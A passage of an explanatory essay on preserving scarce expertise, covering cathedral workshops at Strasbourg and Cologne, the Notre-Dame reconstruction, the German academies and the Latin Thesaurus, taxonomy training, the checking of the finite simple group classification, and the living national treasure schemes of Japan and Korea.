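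Ogilvie doubts that travelling journeymen carried many methods from one workshop to another. She argues that they spent much of their time looking for work while their skills decayed, that they rarely left their own cultural region, and that Germany and Austria remained technologically stagnant despite years of compulsory travel.

The model also assumes that an apprentice can recognise the better method. This is reasonable for bootmaking, because he can count the hours each method takes. The assumption would not have held for the schoolmasters Ragimbold and Radolf, who could not tell which of two conflicting answers about a triangle was correct.

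### When people stopped building cathedrals

Cathedral masons were somewhat separate from the town guilds. *Bauhüttenwesen als Teil des Immateriellen Kulturerbes der UNESCO*, a German article on cathedral workshops, says the masons travelled between building sites all over Europe and formed their own brotherhoods, which covered many towns and were bound only by their own rules. In 1459 the masters of the workshops in the Holy Roman Empire met at Regensburg to agree on statutes. They made Strasbourg the supreme workshop, with final authority in disputes between the others.

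Much of the money for cathedrals came from indulgences, which the Church granted to donors to reduce the punishment for their sins. Martin Luther attacked indulgences, and the Reformation cut off this income. Cities were also losing power. The Urban Activist's *The true custodians of the cathedrals* describes how many large church projects then stopped. Work on the church at Ulm ended in 1543 and at Cologne in about 1560. The builders' crane stayed on Cologne's unfinished south tower for three centuries.

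Both churches got their workshops back in the nineteenth century, when Gothic architecture returned to fashion. Cologne's new builders had the medieval drawing of the west front, whose two halves had been found in Darmstadt in 1814 and in Paris in 1816. The masons practised by repairing the old choir before they built anything new. They finished the cathedral to the medieval design in 1880, but with an iron frame under the roof instead of medieval carpentry. Stone-cutting had come back partly because masons could study examples of it in every old wall, whereas nobody needed old-fashioned carpentry to finish the building.

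### Eight hundred years on one building

Strasbourg's cathedral workshop never closed. It belongs to the Œuvre Notre-Dame, a foundation first recorded in 1224. The cathedral clergy had set it up to manage gifts and supervise the building work, and the city took control of it in the 1280s. After builders completed the spire in 1439, the cathedral mainly needed repairs, which the foundation could fund from its land and houses.

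The Ministère de la Culture's *Les savoir-faire de la Fondation de l'Œuvre Notre-Dame appliqués à la cathédrale*, a 2017 entry in France's national inventory of living traditions, is the fullest account of the foundation's present work. The foundation then had 33 employees, of whom 22 planned and carried out the technical work. The rest were mostly administrators and archivists. The workshop has shrunk a little since 2006, when the Association philomathique's *Visite des ateliers de l'Oeuvre Notre-Dame* recorded 40 employees, including 24 craftspeople. OpenAgenda's *Dans les coulisses de la cathédrale de Strasbourg* lists stone-cutting, sculpture, conservation, forging and lead casting among the workshop's trades.

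Apprentices learn the basics through ordinary vocational courses and the rest by watching and copying the workshop's own craftspeople. They cut stone by hand, which the Ministère de la Culture describes as rare even among the compagnons, France's associations of travelling craftsmen. The ministry adds that no other cathedral workshop still works entirely by hand, but this claim deserves some caution because the foundation's own staff drafted the ministry's entry.

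The work never ends because rain, frost and dirty air keep wearing away the stone, and a building this large always has some part in need of repair. DW's *The unique German trade of 'Bauhüttenwesen'* calls such churches "eternal construction sites". The timing of the work depends on decay, whereas at Japan's Ise Shrine it follows a calendar. According to the inventory entry, continuous work is essential because nobody could pass on the skills if it stopped, and craftspeople who also took on other buildings would lose their specialised knowledge of this one.

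The Ville de Strasbourg's *Compte administratif 2021* reports that the foundation took in €4.1 million that year and spent €3.1 million on running costs, more than half of it on staff.

| Main sources of income, 2021 | € million |
| --- | --- |
| City subsidy | 1.6 |
| Rents from buildings | 0.9 |
| Tickets to the cathedral's viewing platform | 0.7 |
| Donations and sponsorship | 0.6 |
| Timber sales | 0.2 |

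Rents and timber from property donated over centuries brought in only about a quarter of the total. The city is the largest single funder, and its mayor also runs the foundation and hires the staff. The endowment gives the workshop some protection from a bad year, but the workshop could not continue at its present size if the city withdrew.

The foundation came close to ending during the French Revolution, although the City of Strasbourg Museums' *Building · Preserving · Handing on* (2026), which announces an exhibition for its eight-hundredth anniversary, says nobody ever questioned its existence. In 1793 revolutionaries turned the cathedral into a Temple of Reason, and the state took over the foundation's property. Ten years later Napoleon's government gave the administration back to the city, on condition that the income go only to the cathedral. A later government could undo the seizure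 because the French state, unlike Henry VIII, had put the property under its own managers, and because the cathedral still stood and needed repairs.

Although the workshop employed craftsmen continuously, it preserved the skills that repairs called for and lost others. In 2008 one of its craftsmen rediscovered the polka, a stonecutter's axe with one edge in line with the handle and the other across it. Earlier masons had used it on the cathedral, and once the workshop relearned how to cut with it, it could properly match the finish of the old stones. In 2016 the foundation was also working on how to reconstruct Gothic vaults by medieval methods, since people who repair a finished cathedral seldom have to build a vault.

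### Cologne and the other workshops

On 17 December 2020, a UNESCO committee added the cathedral workshops to its register of good practices for safeguarding living traditions, according to the Bauhütte Wiesenkirche's *UNESCO*. Eighteen workshops in Germany, France, Austria, Switzerland and Norway had applied together. The list from Medienservice Sachsen, the press service of the state of Saxony, includes Cologne, Freiburg, Ulm, Vienna and Trondheim, as well as a workshop in Dresden that looks after the Zwinger palace rather than a church.

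The eighteen workshops are funded in different ways. The state runs those at Bamberg, Passau and Regensburg, while a foundation runs the one at Basel. At Cologne, an association that citizens founded in 1842 to finish the cathedral still pays for much of its upkeep. The Cologne workshop employs glaziers, roofers and scaffolders as well as stonemasons. Few of the eighteen have run as continuously as Strasbourg's. Freiburg's has, but Cologne's and Ulm's had to start again, and construction of Linz's cathedral began only in 1862.

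Each workshop is small and knows its own building best, so a mistaken habit could last a long time there. Since 1975 their heads have met every year in a different place to compare problems, according to Dombaumeister e.V., their European association. The meetings provide some of the exchange between workshops that travelling masons used to provide, and visiting compagnons still spend time in the Strasbourg workshop.

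### The fire at Notre-Dame de Paris

Strasbourg has the only cathedral workshop left in France. Elsewhere, regional offices of the culture ministry hire private firms to repair cathedrals. So when Notre-Dame de Paris caught fire on 15 April 2019, it had no permanent team of masons and carpenters. The fire destroyed the lead roof, the medieval oak frame beneath it and a nineteenth-century spire, which broke through the stone vault as it fell. France had to find out what reserve it had, meaning the expertise available when something fails, before new training can take effect.

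Ministers announced soon afterwards that craftspeople had the necessary skills, handed down from generation to generation, according to the Ministère de la Culture. At the same time they launched Chantiers de France, a scheme to train more carpenters, masons and stonecutters, so they evidently thought there were too few. A basic French certificate in such trades usually takes two years, which fitted within the five years President Macron had allowed for the rebuilding.

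The ministers were right about most of the crafts. The Ministère de la Culture counted more than 300 firms and workshops and more than 3,000 craftspeople who eventually took part. France has thousands of protected buildings, and their owners, including the state, order repairs every year. Stonecutters, lead roofers, glaziers and organ builders therefore had regular customers before the fire. Ordinary construction had little use for their skills, but public spending on old buildings had created a market for them.

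Restoration firms, however, had little reason to keep people in practice at hewing beams by hand, because sawmills are much faster. Medieval carpenters squared an oak trunk with axes while the wood was still green. They marked straight lines along it, cut notches down to the lines, split away the wood between the notches and smoothed the face with a broad axe. A hewer can follow a slight curve in the trunk, while a saw goes straight and cuts across the grain.

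Some carpenters had learned anyway at Guédelon in Burgundy, where builders have been constructing a castle since 1997 with thirteenth-century methods, partly so that archaeologists can test ideas about how medieval people worked. Nobody is buying the castle, but about 300,000 visitors a year pay to watch, and their tickets support the carpenters, masons and blacksmiths. Other carpenters had learned through Charpentiers sans Frontières ("Carpenters Without Borders"), a network that the ethnologist François Calame started in the 1990s, whose members meet for short projects with hand tools.

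In the summer of 2020, members of this network built a full-size copy of one of the nave's roof trusses in about a week, and that September they raised it in front of the cathedral. They knew its shape from a survey of the whole frame that two architects, Rémi Fromont and Cédric Trentesaux, had made in 2014. The demonstration strengthened the case for hewing the new frame by hand. Two firms, Ateliers Perrault and Atelier Desmonts, made the frames for the choir and the nave. They drew on carpenters from Guédelon and from Charpentiers sans Frontières, including some from Britain and the United States, and other carpenters learned beside them. A forge in Alsace made about sixty axes for the work.

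The newcomers were already professional carpenters who knew how to lay out a frame and cut its joints. They had to learn only one new technique, which is much easier than learning the whole trade. They also had time to learn it, because the hewing started only around the end of 2022, more than three and a half years after the fire. Before then, workers had to make the cathedral safe, and the state had to decide what to build and have the oaks felled. Both frames were in place by March 2024, and the cathedral reopened that December.

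Money was not a constraint at that stage. According to Rebâtir Notre-Dame de Paris' *Rapport d'activité 2023-2024*, almost all the funds of the public body in charge came from a national appeal, and donors gave more than €800 million. *Le chantier de la cathédrale de Notre-Dame* (2025), a report by France's national auditors, the Cour des comptes, nevertheless concludes that donations will not cover all the restoration work that the fire interrupted.

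Notre-Dame is therefore encouraging evidence about reserves, but the circumstances were favorable. The training lag, the time between starting to train people and being able to rely on them, was shorter than the wait before anyone needed them. Anybody could also inspect a finished beam and compare it with a medieval one. The carpenters who could teach the others were available because of a tourist attraction and a group of enthusiasts, neither of which had been set up to prepare for a cathedral fire.

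## Academies: permanent posts, long projects and proofs few people can check

Germany's academies of sciences keep scholars in practice by having them work on editions and dictionaries that take decades to finish, much as decaying stone keeps cathedral workshops in practice. The academies are learned societies with elected members, but they also employ researchers. The federal and state governments fund the researchers' work because hardly anyone else would pay what it costs.

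### Public money for very long projects

Germany's federal and state governments have funded the German Academies' Programme together since 1979/80. In 2026 it has 130 projects and more than €82 million in funding, according to Akademienunion's *Das Akademienprogramm startet mit zehn neuen Vorhaben ins Jahr 2026* (2026). The ten new projects include a grammar of Middle Low German, an edition of papyri from crocodile and human mummies, and an online collection of the basic vocabularies of up to 1,500 languages. The Heidelberger Akademie der Wissenschaften, which runs the vocabulary project, gives the project's budget as €520,000 a year for fifteen years.

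The governments set the conditions in an agreement, GWK (2026), named after their joint science conference. A project must normally last between twelve and twenty-five years and need at least €120,000 a year, and the work must not be better suited to a university or another body. The federal government and the state where the work takes place each pay half. But the governments approve the money year by year and can end the whole agreement with two years' notice, and the projects have no independent income to fall back on, as a monastery had from its farmland.

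In 2018 the academies received 66 outlines and put forward 13 full proposals, of which three got funding, according to the Wissenschaftsrat's *Wissenschaftspolitische Stellungnahme zum Akademienprogramm* (2020), an evaluation by the council that advises German governments on science. Quality was only part of the reason so few succeeded, because some states agree to a new project only when an old one ends and frees its money. A commission uses independent reviews to recommend projects, and later checks whether they still deserve support. The academies and Germany's main research funder each name half of its voting members. The Wissenschaftsrat advised reviewing each project about every six years, and asking seriously by the twelfth year whether its original plan still made sense.

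Between 2009 and 2018 the programme's budget grew from about €47 million to almost €67 million, while the number of projects fell from 157 to fewer than 150. Wages rose, and the academies began giving new projects enough staff at the start to finish on time. About 90 per cent of a project's costs are for staff, so the programme is mainly a way of employing scholars.

The programme is less clearly a way of preserving expertise. The academies told the Wissenschaftsrat that their projects serve as centres of competence for small subjects, such as Hittite studies, and for skills such as reading old handwriting and inscriptions. The Wissenschaftsrat replied that nobody could yet say exactly what the programme did for small subjects. Officially, the governments are funding an edition or a dictionary, and the expertise is a by-product. When the edition is finished, its money can go to a different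 subject. The academies distinguish these long-term projects from permanent tasks, which have no end date.

Most of the posts are not guaranteed to be permanent either. The Wissenschaftsrat recommended permanent contracts only for staff whose skills a very long project could not do without. For everyone else it recommended the fixed-term contracts that German law allows in research.

A funder can also narrow what a programme covers. The academies used to run fourteen projects that recorded long series of observations in the natural sciences. In 2004 the Wissenschaftsrat recommended limiting the programme to the humanities and neighbouring subjects, and the last of these projects left it in 2015. Four moved to universities, academies or other institutions, and a fifth continued for some years on grants.

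The governments have now agreed to fund something closer to a permanent task. From January 2027, a centre for German lexicography, spread over seven academies at first, will receive just under €3 million a year to describe the language as it changes. Akademie der Wissenschaften in Hamburg's *Bund und Länder stärken die Einbindung der Akademie in deutschlandweite Forschungsverbünde* (2026) welcomes this as the academies' entry into lasting federal and state funding, but the agreement runs only until the end of 2033. The governments will decide what happens next after an outside evaluation in 2032.

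### How to write an entry in the Latin dictionary

The *Thesaurus linguae Latinae*, or "treasury of the Latin language", is much older than the programme that now pays for it. Five German-speaking academies decided in 1893 to produce a dictionary based on every surviving Latin text up to about AD 600. They expected to finish in about fifteen years, but by then they had reached only the letter D.

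The two world wars slowed them further. Many of the staff died in combat early in the first, and during the second the project moved its paper slips to a monastery to protect them from bombing (Artdaily, *Latin dictionary's journey*). An international committee has governed the project since 1949, and more than thirty academies and learned societies now support it. The dictionary is about 80 per cent complete, according to its own brochure, *Thesaurus linguae Latinae* (2025).

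Work on the Thesaurus linguae Latinae takes place at the Bavarian Academy in Munich. At the end of 2025 the project's staff list had a general editor, three other editors and eleven researchers, four of whom were visiting fellows. Another five people worked on auxiliary contracts, including a volunteer and the previous general editor, who had retired. These twenty people are close to a standing corps for one narrow skill, although they have plenty to do every day.

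An entry starts with a box of slips. The archive has about ten million of them, each with a passage in which a word occurs. The slips cover every word in texts up to roughly the end of the second century, but only remarkable uses in later texts. The writer looks up each passage in modern editions, checks that the manuscripts contain the word, and decides what it means there. The writer then sorts the passages into groups and subgroups, usually in order of date, to show how the word's use developed. The explanations are also in Latin, to avoid imposing the distinctions of a modern language.

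Someone with a doctorate in Latin still has to learn how to do this. Shedd (2023), in *Retractationes on a Year at the TLL*, described outlining about a dozen words in a first year as the American fellow. One was *rivus*, a stream, which occurs in 76 passages of Roman legal texts. For each passage, Shedd had to ask whether the stream was natural or an aqueduct, and whether it was just a boundary between properties. Shedd had planned the entry for *revivo* around the meaning "to come back to life". After dozens of passages and more than one draft, Shedd found a work wrongly attributed to Augustine in which the verb meant bringing somebody else back to life. This was the only such case, but Shedd had to rearrange the whole entry to fit it in.

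Earlier dictionaries can help or mislead. Some report that Cicero used *rideo*, "I laugh", with the preposition *de* to mean laughing about something. Shedd noticed that Cicero often uses *de* to introduce a new topic, and that no other Latin author before the Christians combines the words in that sense. The dictionaries had probably misread Cicero, and a beginner who copied them would have repeated the mistake in a larger, more authoritative dictionary.

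A fellow works through drafts with an experienced editor, often discussing a single passage for hours. Hillen, Baraz and Gitner (2015), in *„Postdoc“ in lateinischer Lexikographie*, compared this to an apprentice working with a master craftsman. The two former fellows among them suggested calling fellows travelling journeymen. Fellows publish entries under their own names, even as beginners. The most recent part of the dictionary, from *reus* to *robustus*, fills 168 columns and has 27 authors, including Shedd.

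After the editor has revised an entry, the general editor and outside specialists check it. None of them will have read all the passages as closely as the writer has, but the entry quotes passages with enough context for a reader who knows Latin to see whether the proposed meaning fits. For common words the entry prints only a selection, so the reader could not easily tell if the writer had left out a passage that didn't fit. Users of the dictionary still get most of the evidence along with the conclusion, whereas Ragimbold and Radolf had a theorem without its proof.

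Most people who learn the work soon leave. By 2015 the dictionary had had 364 authors, and four fifths of them were early-career scholars who stayed for two years on average. More than 60 per cent of these scholars went on to careers in research, usually as professors. There had been thirty American fellows by then, and eighteen of them were professors in the United States. Some people stay in Munich or come back. Adam Gitner, who co-wrote that 2015 article, left for a post in Indiana but is now on the dictionary's staff.

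This turnover suits the Thesaurus because universities train its future applicants and pay its former fellows to keep reading Latin. It has a pool of competent people without having to employ them all. But it depends on those universities and has no say in whether they cut their Latin departments.

Foreign funders can withdraw too. The American fellowship has sent someone to Munich every year since 1984, but in spring 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, ended its grant. The Society for Classical Studies paid for the current fellow and the next one from its own funds. Donors then covered the 2026–27 fellowship within two months, helped by a foundation that matched their gifts three to one, and the fundraisers began raising money for the following year. The fellowship survived because many classicists giving a few hundred dollars each can pay for one person, though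 they could hardly pay for twenty this way.

The dictionary should reach its last word by 2050, according to The Independent. The Thesaurus linguae Latinae announced that the union of German academies had agreed in late 2023 to fund it for twelve more years, with the prospect of another thirteen. The first 80 per cent of the dictionary took about 125 years to publish, counting from the first part in 1900, an average of 0.64 per cent a year. Finishing the rest in 25 years would require 0.8 per cent a year, a quarter faster. That seems possible, since the earlier average includes two world wars, but the founders' estimate is a reason for caution.

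If the staff do finish, the academy will have to decide what to do with the people who can write such entries. They could revise the early volumes, which are based on editions more than a century old. Otherwise the training will end when the project does.

### Training specialists without creating jobs

Taxonomists, who name and classify organisms, face a similar problem. For some groups of animals and plants, only a handful of people may be able to tell the species apart reliably. In 1989 the board of the US National Science Foundation warned that this expertise was shrinking. In 1994 the foundation announced its first competition for Partnerships for Enhancing Expertise in Taxonomy, or PEET. The Scientist's *Notebook* reported at the time that the foundation was worried about the dwindling number of young taxonomists. Field Museum's *The PEET Program* lists the program's aims as research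 on poorly known groups, training new experts and putting taxonomic resources on the web.

PEET paid established specialists to take on students and teach them about a neglected group of organisms. This dealt with the most urgent danger, that the last expert would retire without a pupil. But each grant lasted only a few years and did not oblige any institution to hire the students afterwards. A student who had learned to identify an obscure family of mites then had to find a university or museum that wanted that skill.

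The foundation's verdict was favourable, and Rodman and Cody (2003) held the programme up as a model in *The Taxonomic Impediment Overcome*. It had encouraged some American institutions to hire permanent staff, a real achievement for a training grant. But 2003 was too soon to tell whether PEET's students would have careers in the field, because a student who began a doctorate with the first awards would have finished it only a few years earlier. Other taxonomists continued to complain that the underlying problems were unsolved. In *Reflections on PEET, the Partnerships for Enhancing Expertise in Taxonomy*, Rodman (2007), by then retired from the foundation, discussed the programme's "tribulations" along with its hopes.

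Later evidence about the whole field is mixed. In the survey behind *Publication practice in Taxonomy* (2022), more than half of the taxonomists who responded were established or late in their careers, and only about 7.5 per cent were graduate students, roughly the same share as were retired. This suggests that taxonomy as a whole was still short of successors. But the survey was about publishing, so students who had published little may have ignored it, and it covered many countries that PEET never reached.

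*Hitting the right target*, an article on invasive plants, cites research that found a growing number of people describing new flowering plants. It notes, however, that describing one new species is much easier than revising a whole group, which means comparing all the group's known species and deciding which are distinct. Amateurs often describe new species, but revising a group usually takes formal training and long-term employment. The number of active taxonomists could therefore rise while the number who can check the classification of a difficult group falls.

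The Thesaurus also trains more people than it can keep. Its former fellows mostly find work because universities want Latin teachers, and teaching Latin uses much of what they learned in Munich. Few employers want a specialist in one family of mites. A programme that trains such specialists also needs to pay for some permanent posts, or it will have to train replacements each time they leave.

### A theorem that its own checkers had to repair

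Mathematicians faced this problem with one of the longest proofs ever written. A group is a collection of operations that can be done one after another and undone, such as the rotations that leave a shape looking the same. A regular hexagon has six such rotations, including the one that leaves it in place, and this group can be built from a group of two rotations and a group of three. The group of a regular pentagon's five rotations cannot be broken down this way. Groups that cannot be broken down are called simple, and every finite group is built from simple ones, somewhat as every whole number is a product of primes.

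The classification theorem lists all the finite simple groups. They are the rotations of regular polygons with a prime number of sides, the rearrangements of five or more objects that an even number of swaps can produce, several infinite families related to matrices, and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. Mathematicians in many fields use the list. To prove something about all finite groups, they can often reduce the question to simple groups and then go through the list. They don't need to understand why the list is complete, but their results could be wrong if it isn't.

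The proof that the list is complete works by contradiction. Mathematicians suppose that some finite simple group is missing and consider the smallest one. Any smaller simple group inside it must then be on the list. Walter Feit and John Thompson proved in 1963, in a paper of about 250 pages, that unless the missing group consists only of the rotations of a polygon, it contains an operation that undoes itself when repeated. Group theorists then look at all the operations that give the same result whether done before or after this one. They compare this part of the group with the corresponding parts of known groups, and try to show that the supposedly missing group is already on the list.

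The classification of finite simple groups is hard to prove because the proof splits into a great many cases, each with its own methods, and none can be left out. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the proof, mostly between the 1950s and the early 1980s, in several hundred articles totaling more than 10,000 pages. Daniel Gorenstein, who had done most to plan and coordinate the work, announced in 1983 that it was finished.

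It was not, because the case of "quasithin" groups was still unproved. These groups are small in a technical sense that leaves the usual methods too little to work with. Geoffrey Mason had written about 800 pages on them but had neither completed nor published the manuscript. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith eventually proved the case from the beginning, in two volumes of more than 1,200 pages that appeared in 2004. Mathematicians had relied for about twenty years on a theorem with a large gap in its proof, although its list turned out to be right.

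Four years later, Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon filled a smaller gap. The original proof had skipped a case because of an old mistake in calculating a property of M22, one of the sporadic groups. A skipped case is the hardest kind of error for a reader to find, because every argument on the page may be correct, and only someone who knows which cases should be there can notice that one is missing.

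Aschbacher, Smith, Harada and Solomon had all worked on the classification when it was still an open problem. The profession was relying on people trained decades earlier and was not replacing them. Gorenstein's announcement had made the subject much less attractive to newcomers. Young mathematicians get jobs by proving new theorems, so spending ten years learning to check an old one that everybody already believed would have been a poor career choice.

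Gorenstein saw the danger and, with Richard Lyons and Solomon, began a shorter proof in a series of books that a trained reader could follow without hunting through hundreds of articles. They had an advantage over the first authors because they knew from the start which groups they would find. Gorenstein died in 1992, two years before the first volume appeared. The sixth came out in 2005 and the seventh only in 2018. By 2023 there were ten, the last two co-written by Inna Capdeboscq. Lyons and Solomon, like Aschbacher, were born in the 1940s.

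The new proof will make the argument much easier to learn. It is only partly an independent check, because people who worked on the old proof are writing it, and it assumes some earlier results, including Aschbacher and Smith's theorem on quasithin groups. Ulrich Meierfrankenfeld, Bernd Stellmacher and Gernot Stroth have led a separate effort to prove a large part of the classification by a different method. Agreement between the two proofs would be stronger evidence than either alone.

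No institution was responsible for making sure that somebody could still check the classification, or for replacing experts who retired. Universities employed these experts to teach and do new research, funding agencies gave them grants, and the American Mathematical Society published the books. The Thesaurus has a general editor who must find another writer if one leaves, whereas the rewritten proof has depended on a few mathematicians choosing to spend their later careers on it.

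Computers can take over part of the checking. In 2012 Georges Gonthier and colleagues finished a computer-checked proof of Feit and Thompson's theorem after six years of work. Readers no longer have to trust that someone checked the hundreds of intermediate steps carefully, though people must still confirm that the formal statement means what they think it does. Gonthier's team worked from two later books in which other group theorists had reorganised and simplified the 1963 proof, so they too relied on people who had worked to understand a theorem that was already proved.

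## Living national treasures in Japan and Korea: paying named masters

Japan and South Korea keep official lists of masters of traditional arts and crafts. Each government names the masters, pays them every year and requires them to train successors. Officials call each recognised person or group a "holder" of the art or technique, but the everyday term is "living national treasure". No official list names the mathematicians who can still check the classification of finite simple groups.

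### Choosing arts for excellence instead of danger

Japan passed its Law for the Protection of Cultural Properties in 1950, after looters and black-market dealers had taken many of its art objects and a fire had destroyed seventh-century murals at the Horyuji temple. *Excellence and authenticity* (Aikawa-Faure, 2014) describes how the law also protected skills, which it gave the new name "intangible cultural property". The law covered even crafts that had gone out of use, such as armour-making, and directed help to arts that would probably disappear without state support.

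By 1954 the government had selected 113 performing arts and 42 crafts. All but one of the performing arts were folk traditions. Noh and Kabuki, the most famous forms of Japanese theatre, were not on the list, presumably because nobody expected them to disappear. Many people thought this absurd because they read the list as a ranking of the nation's best arts, although its purpose was to help arts at risk of dying out.

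A 1954 revision of the law removed risk of extinction from the criteria. Since then an art has needed outstanding artistic value, an especially important place in the history of its field, or a lesser degree of either along with a strong regional or stylistic character. The revision also put folk traditions in a separate category, and until 1975 the state did little for them except keep records. The government named the first 30 holders in 1955.

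### What a holder receives and owes

The education minister proposes candidates to the Council for Cultural Affairs, which consults experts and decides whether to recommend them, according to *What Is a Holder of Important Intangible Cultural Heritage?*, a summary by Japan's tourism ministry (MLIT). Officials first investigate each candidate in secret to keep politicians from interfering. Besides skill, they consider the candidate's health, earlier awards, personality, standing among colleagues and number of successors.

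A holder keeps the title until death and receives 2 million yen a year. The money is for improving the holder's own skill, training successors, performing or exhibiting in public, and recording the technique. The state also films holders at work and buys some of what they make, to serve as models for later craftspeople.

The grant of two million yen is less than a full-time job at Japan's minimum wage would pay, so a potter or musician still has to earn a living by selling pots, performing or teaching. The grant covers some of the extra cost of passing the skill on. It could hardly support a master with no customers, let alone the master's pupils.

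The budget for these grants is 232 million yen, which limits the number of individual holders to 116 at a time. That sum is about 0.2 per cent of the total budget of Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs for the 2025 financial year. Some places are usually empty. 文部科学省's *文部科学白書2025* (2026), the education ministry's annual white paper, lists 107 individual holders on 1 May 2026, 54 in the performing arts and 53 in crafts. In July the Council recommended four more, which would have brought the total to 109, so at least two of the 107 had died since May. It recommended three others in October. 文化庁's *「令和8年度重要無形文化財保持者及び選定保存技術保持者・保存団体認定書交付式」を開催しました* (2026), an announcement by the Agency, reports that all seven received their certificates on 16 November. The total should now be about 112, unless more holders have died.

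Those 107 people represented 71 arts, so at least 35 of the arts must have had only one holder. The law ties each designation to a living person, so an art with one holder loses its designation when that person dies. Jiji Press' *4 People Recommended as Living National Treasures in Japan* (2026) reports that this happened to nagauta narimono, the drums and flutes that accompany a kind of Kabuki song, when Tosha Meisho died in February 2026. In July the Council recommended his younger brother Tosha Shuho, who is 79 and has taught at Tokyo University of the Arts. The art itself had never been close to disappearing, because there were other trained players whom the official list didn't mention.

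Some arts have much longer lists. Where performers have to work as an ensemble, the state can recognise the members of a group together, outside the limit of 116. Aichi Prefecture's note *能楽（一般社団法人日本能楽会会員）について* records that 40 Noh performers received this recognition in 1957 and that there were 529 by July 2026, with another 33 about to join. Noh therefore doesn't depend on any one of them. The government subsidises such groups' training and performances rather than paying each member 2 million yen a year.

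### Old masters and late recognition

The seven people who became holders in 2026 had an average age of 82 when the Council recommended them, and the youngest was 67. Recognition can come earlier. Saitama Prefecture's press release *重要無形文化財の保持者の追加認定（各個認定）について* (2025) announced the recommendation of a bamboo-flute player aged 61. But a master who starts receiving the grant at 82 is unlikely to see a new pupil through ten years of training. Investigators ask about successors beforehand, so most holders have presumably been teaching for decades by the time they are chosen. The title therefore rewards training that somebody else has mostly paid for, though it may encourage younger masters to take pupils in the hope of being chosen later.

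Aikawa-Faure reports a complaint that some holders keep the title after they have largely stopped working. They go on receiving what amounts to a modest pension and occupy places that younger masters could fill, because the government never withdraws the title, though in theory it could. The complaint about places is weaker now. There were 114 holders in 2013, almost the maximum, but nine places were free in May 2026.

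Smaller schemes can run out of holders without anyone deciding to end them. Aichi Prefecture designates its own holders, separate from the national ones. The prefectural official 小川 (2026), in *愛知県指定･登録無形文化財の工芸技術*, writes that the prefecture designated an art in 2004 and then no others for about twenty years, while its existing holders died. After a death in 2022, it had no individual holders left. It began designating again in 2025.

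### Skills that are endangered but not admired

Suppose one elderly man still knows how to make a plain kind of fish trap, and he makes it competently but not brilliantly. A scheme that prioritized skills at risk of dying out would rank him near the top, but under the 1954 criteria he would probably get nothing. The trap is not art, historians have not written about it, and he has no pupils to show an investigator. The folklorist Oshima, whom Aikawa-Faure cites, objected that even an art of the greatest historical value cannot be recognized unless somebody still performs it at a very high level. An art in steep decline may fail this test because nobody performs it that well any more.

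According to MEXT's *JAPANESE GOVERNMENT POLICIES IN EDUCATION, SCIENCE AND CULTURE 1993* (1993), the government gave priority to fields that were short of successors. But this priority helped only arts that had already qualified on artistic or historical grounds.

For other practices, the state may pay for a record. By January 2021 it had selected 91 intangible properties and 648 folk practices for recording, some because nobody could find a successor. 文化審議会's *企画調査会報告書* (2021), a report by a committee of the Council, notes that some of these records later helped a practice gain full designation. A film of the old man making his trap would be worth having, but it could not replace him as a teacher.

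The committee concluded that designation alone could not deal with the number of endangered practices. Designation requires a body of academic research, which many practices lack, and a budget for subsidies. So the committee proposed registering endangered practices under looser rules, with financial support still to be worked out. Japan created the register later that year. By May 2026 it contained seven intangible cultural properties and nine folk practices, compared with hundreds that the state had only recorded.

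Officials then found outstanding individuals among the registered practices and decided that they needed stronger support, as the Agency explains in a release reprinted in 山形県's *国の文化財指定・登録の状況について*. In December 2025 the government opened the holder system to "living culture", which includes flower arranging, tea and food. Its first three holders are a 93-year-old master of a formal style of flower arranging, a 93-year-old sake brewer and an 87-year-old Kyoto restaurateur. *池坊專永氏ら3人を人間国宝に 立花・吟醸造り・京料理、生活文化で初の指定答申* (春夏冬, 2026) notes that the brewer has won 26 gold medals at the national sake competition and helped to lead a boom in fine sake. The programme began with endangered arts, but the brewer and the restaurateur both work in trades that still have customers.

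### Paying the people who make the drum skins

In 1975 Japan created another category for techniques needed to preserve other cultural properties, such as repairing old buildings and making particular tools and materials. To qualify, a technique must be indispensable to this work and in need of protection, but it doesn't have to be beautiful. In May 2026 the state recognised 88 such techniques, with 61 individual holders and 40 groups.

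Kyoto City's 2025 list of the groups, *選定保存技術の保持団体*, includes people who tap lacquer trees, smelt steel for swords, lay roofs of cypress bark, beat gold leaf and make silk strings for musical instruments. The individual holders include a man who makes bridges for the shamisen, a three-stringed lute, and another who makes skins for one of the drums used in Noh. If the last maker of these skins died without a pupil, the loss would eventually affect all 529 recognised Noh performers.

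The market for such things is tiny even when the art that uses them thrives, because a theatre with a good drum doesn't need another one soon. Armour is a more extreme case. Nobody has fought in it for well over a century, but museums and temples still own old suits, and the cords that hold them together wear out. In July 2026 the Council recommended recognising a braiding technique used for armour, swords and hanging scrolls, with a 72-year-old woman as its holder, according to 横浜市's *国選定保存技術の選定及び保持者の認定について* (2026). The 1950 law had covered armour-making, and a skill close to it came back under state protection, this time because other objects depended on it.

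The obvious customers for conservation techniques are the owners of old buildings and objects, whom the state subsidises. The education ministry has a plan to secure enough repair work for protected properties to be repaired at proper intervals, and it is trying to forecast that work over the long term. Such work gives craftspeople practice as well as income, although less predictably than for the carpenters at Ise. The state can also create demand for materials. For decades, nearly all the lacquer used in Japan had come from abroad, but in 2015 the Agency told people restoring the most important protected buildings to move to Japanese lacquer. That gave lacquer tappers a reason to train, which an award for the best tapper would not have done.

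Materials remain a weak point. The education ministry's white paper says that traditional tools and raw materials are becoming hard to obtain, and that the government has set aside 99 sites to supply timber, bark, thatch and lacquer for repairing buildings. Trees take far longer to grow than craftsmen take to train, so they have to be planted generations before the repairs they are meant for.

### Korea's ladder

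South Korea passed its own law in 1962, after Japanese colonial rule and the Korean War. Its methods resemble Japan's, but its purpose was to strengthen national identity, so it included folk music, games, ceremonies and village crafts from the beginning. Seven of the first eight items listed came from folk culture. By 2013 the list had grown to 128 items with 180 active holders, or about 1.4 holders per item, compared with 1.5 in Japan in 2026.

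Korea says much more than Japan about how somebody becomes a holder. Aikawa-Faure sets out the steps:

1. A holder finds people to train and recommends the most promising for a state scholarship.
2. After at least five years of training, a student who has become fully competent qualifies as a graduate.
3. The best graduates become assistant instructors, on the holder's recommendation and after an assessment by experts. They help the holder to teach while continuing to learn.
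4. When a new holder is needed, the state has assistant instructors from whom to choose.

Korean holders receive a monthly allowance, health insurance and help with hospital bills. In return they must teach and perform, and the government monitors whether they do. A holder who becomes too ill or frail to continue can become an honorary holder, which preserves the dignity of the title and lets somebody else take over the work. Japan has no equivalent honorary status. If a Korean holder dies and nobody is appointed as a replacement, the item loses its official status.

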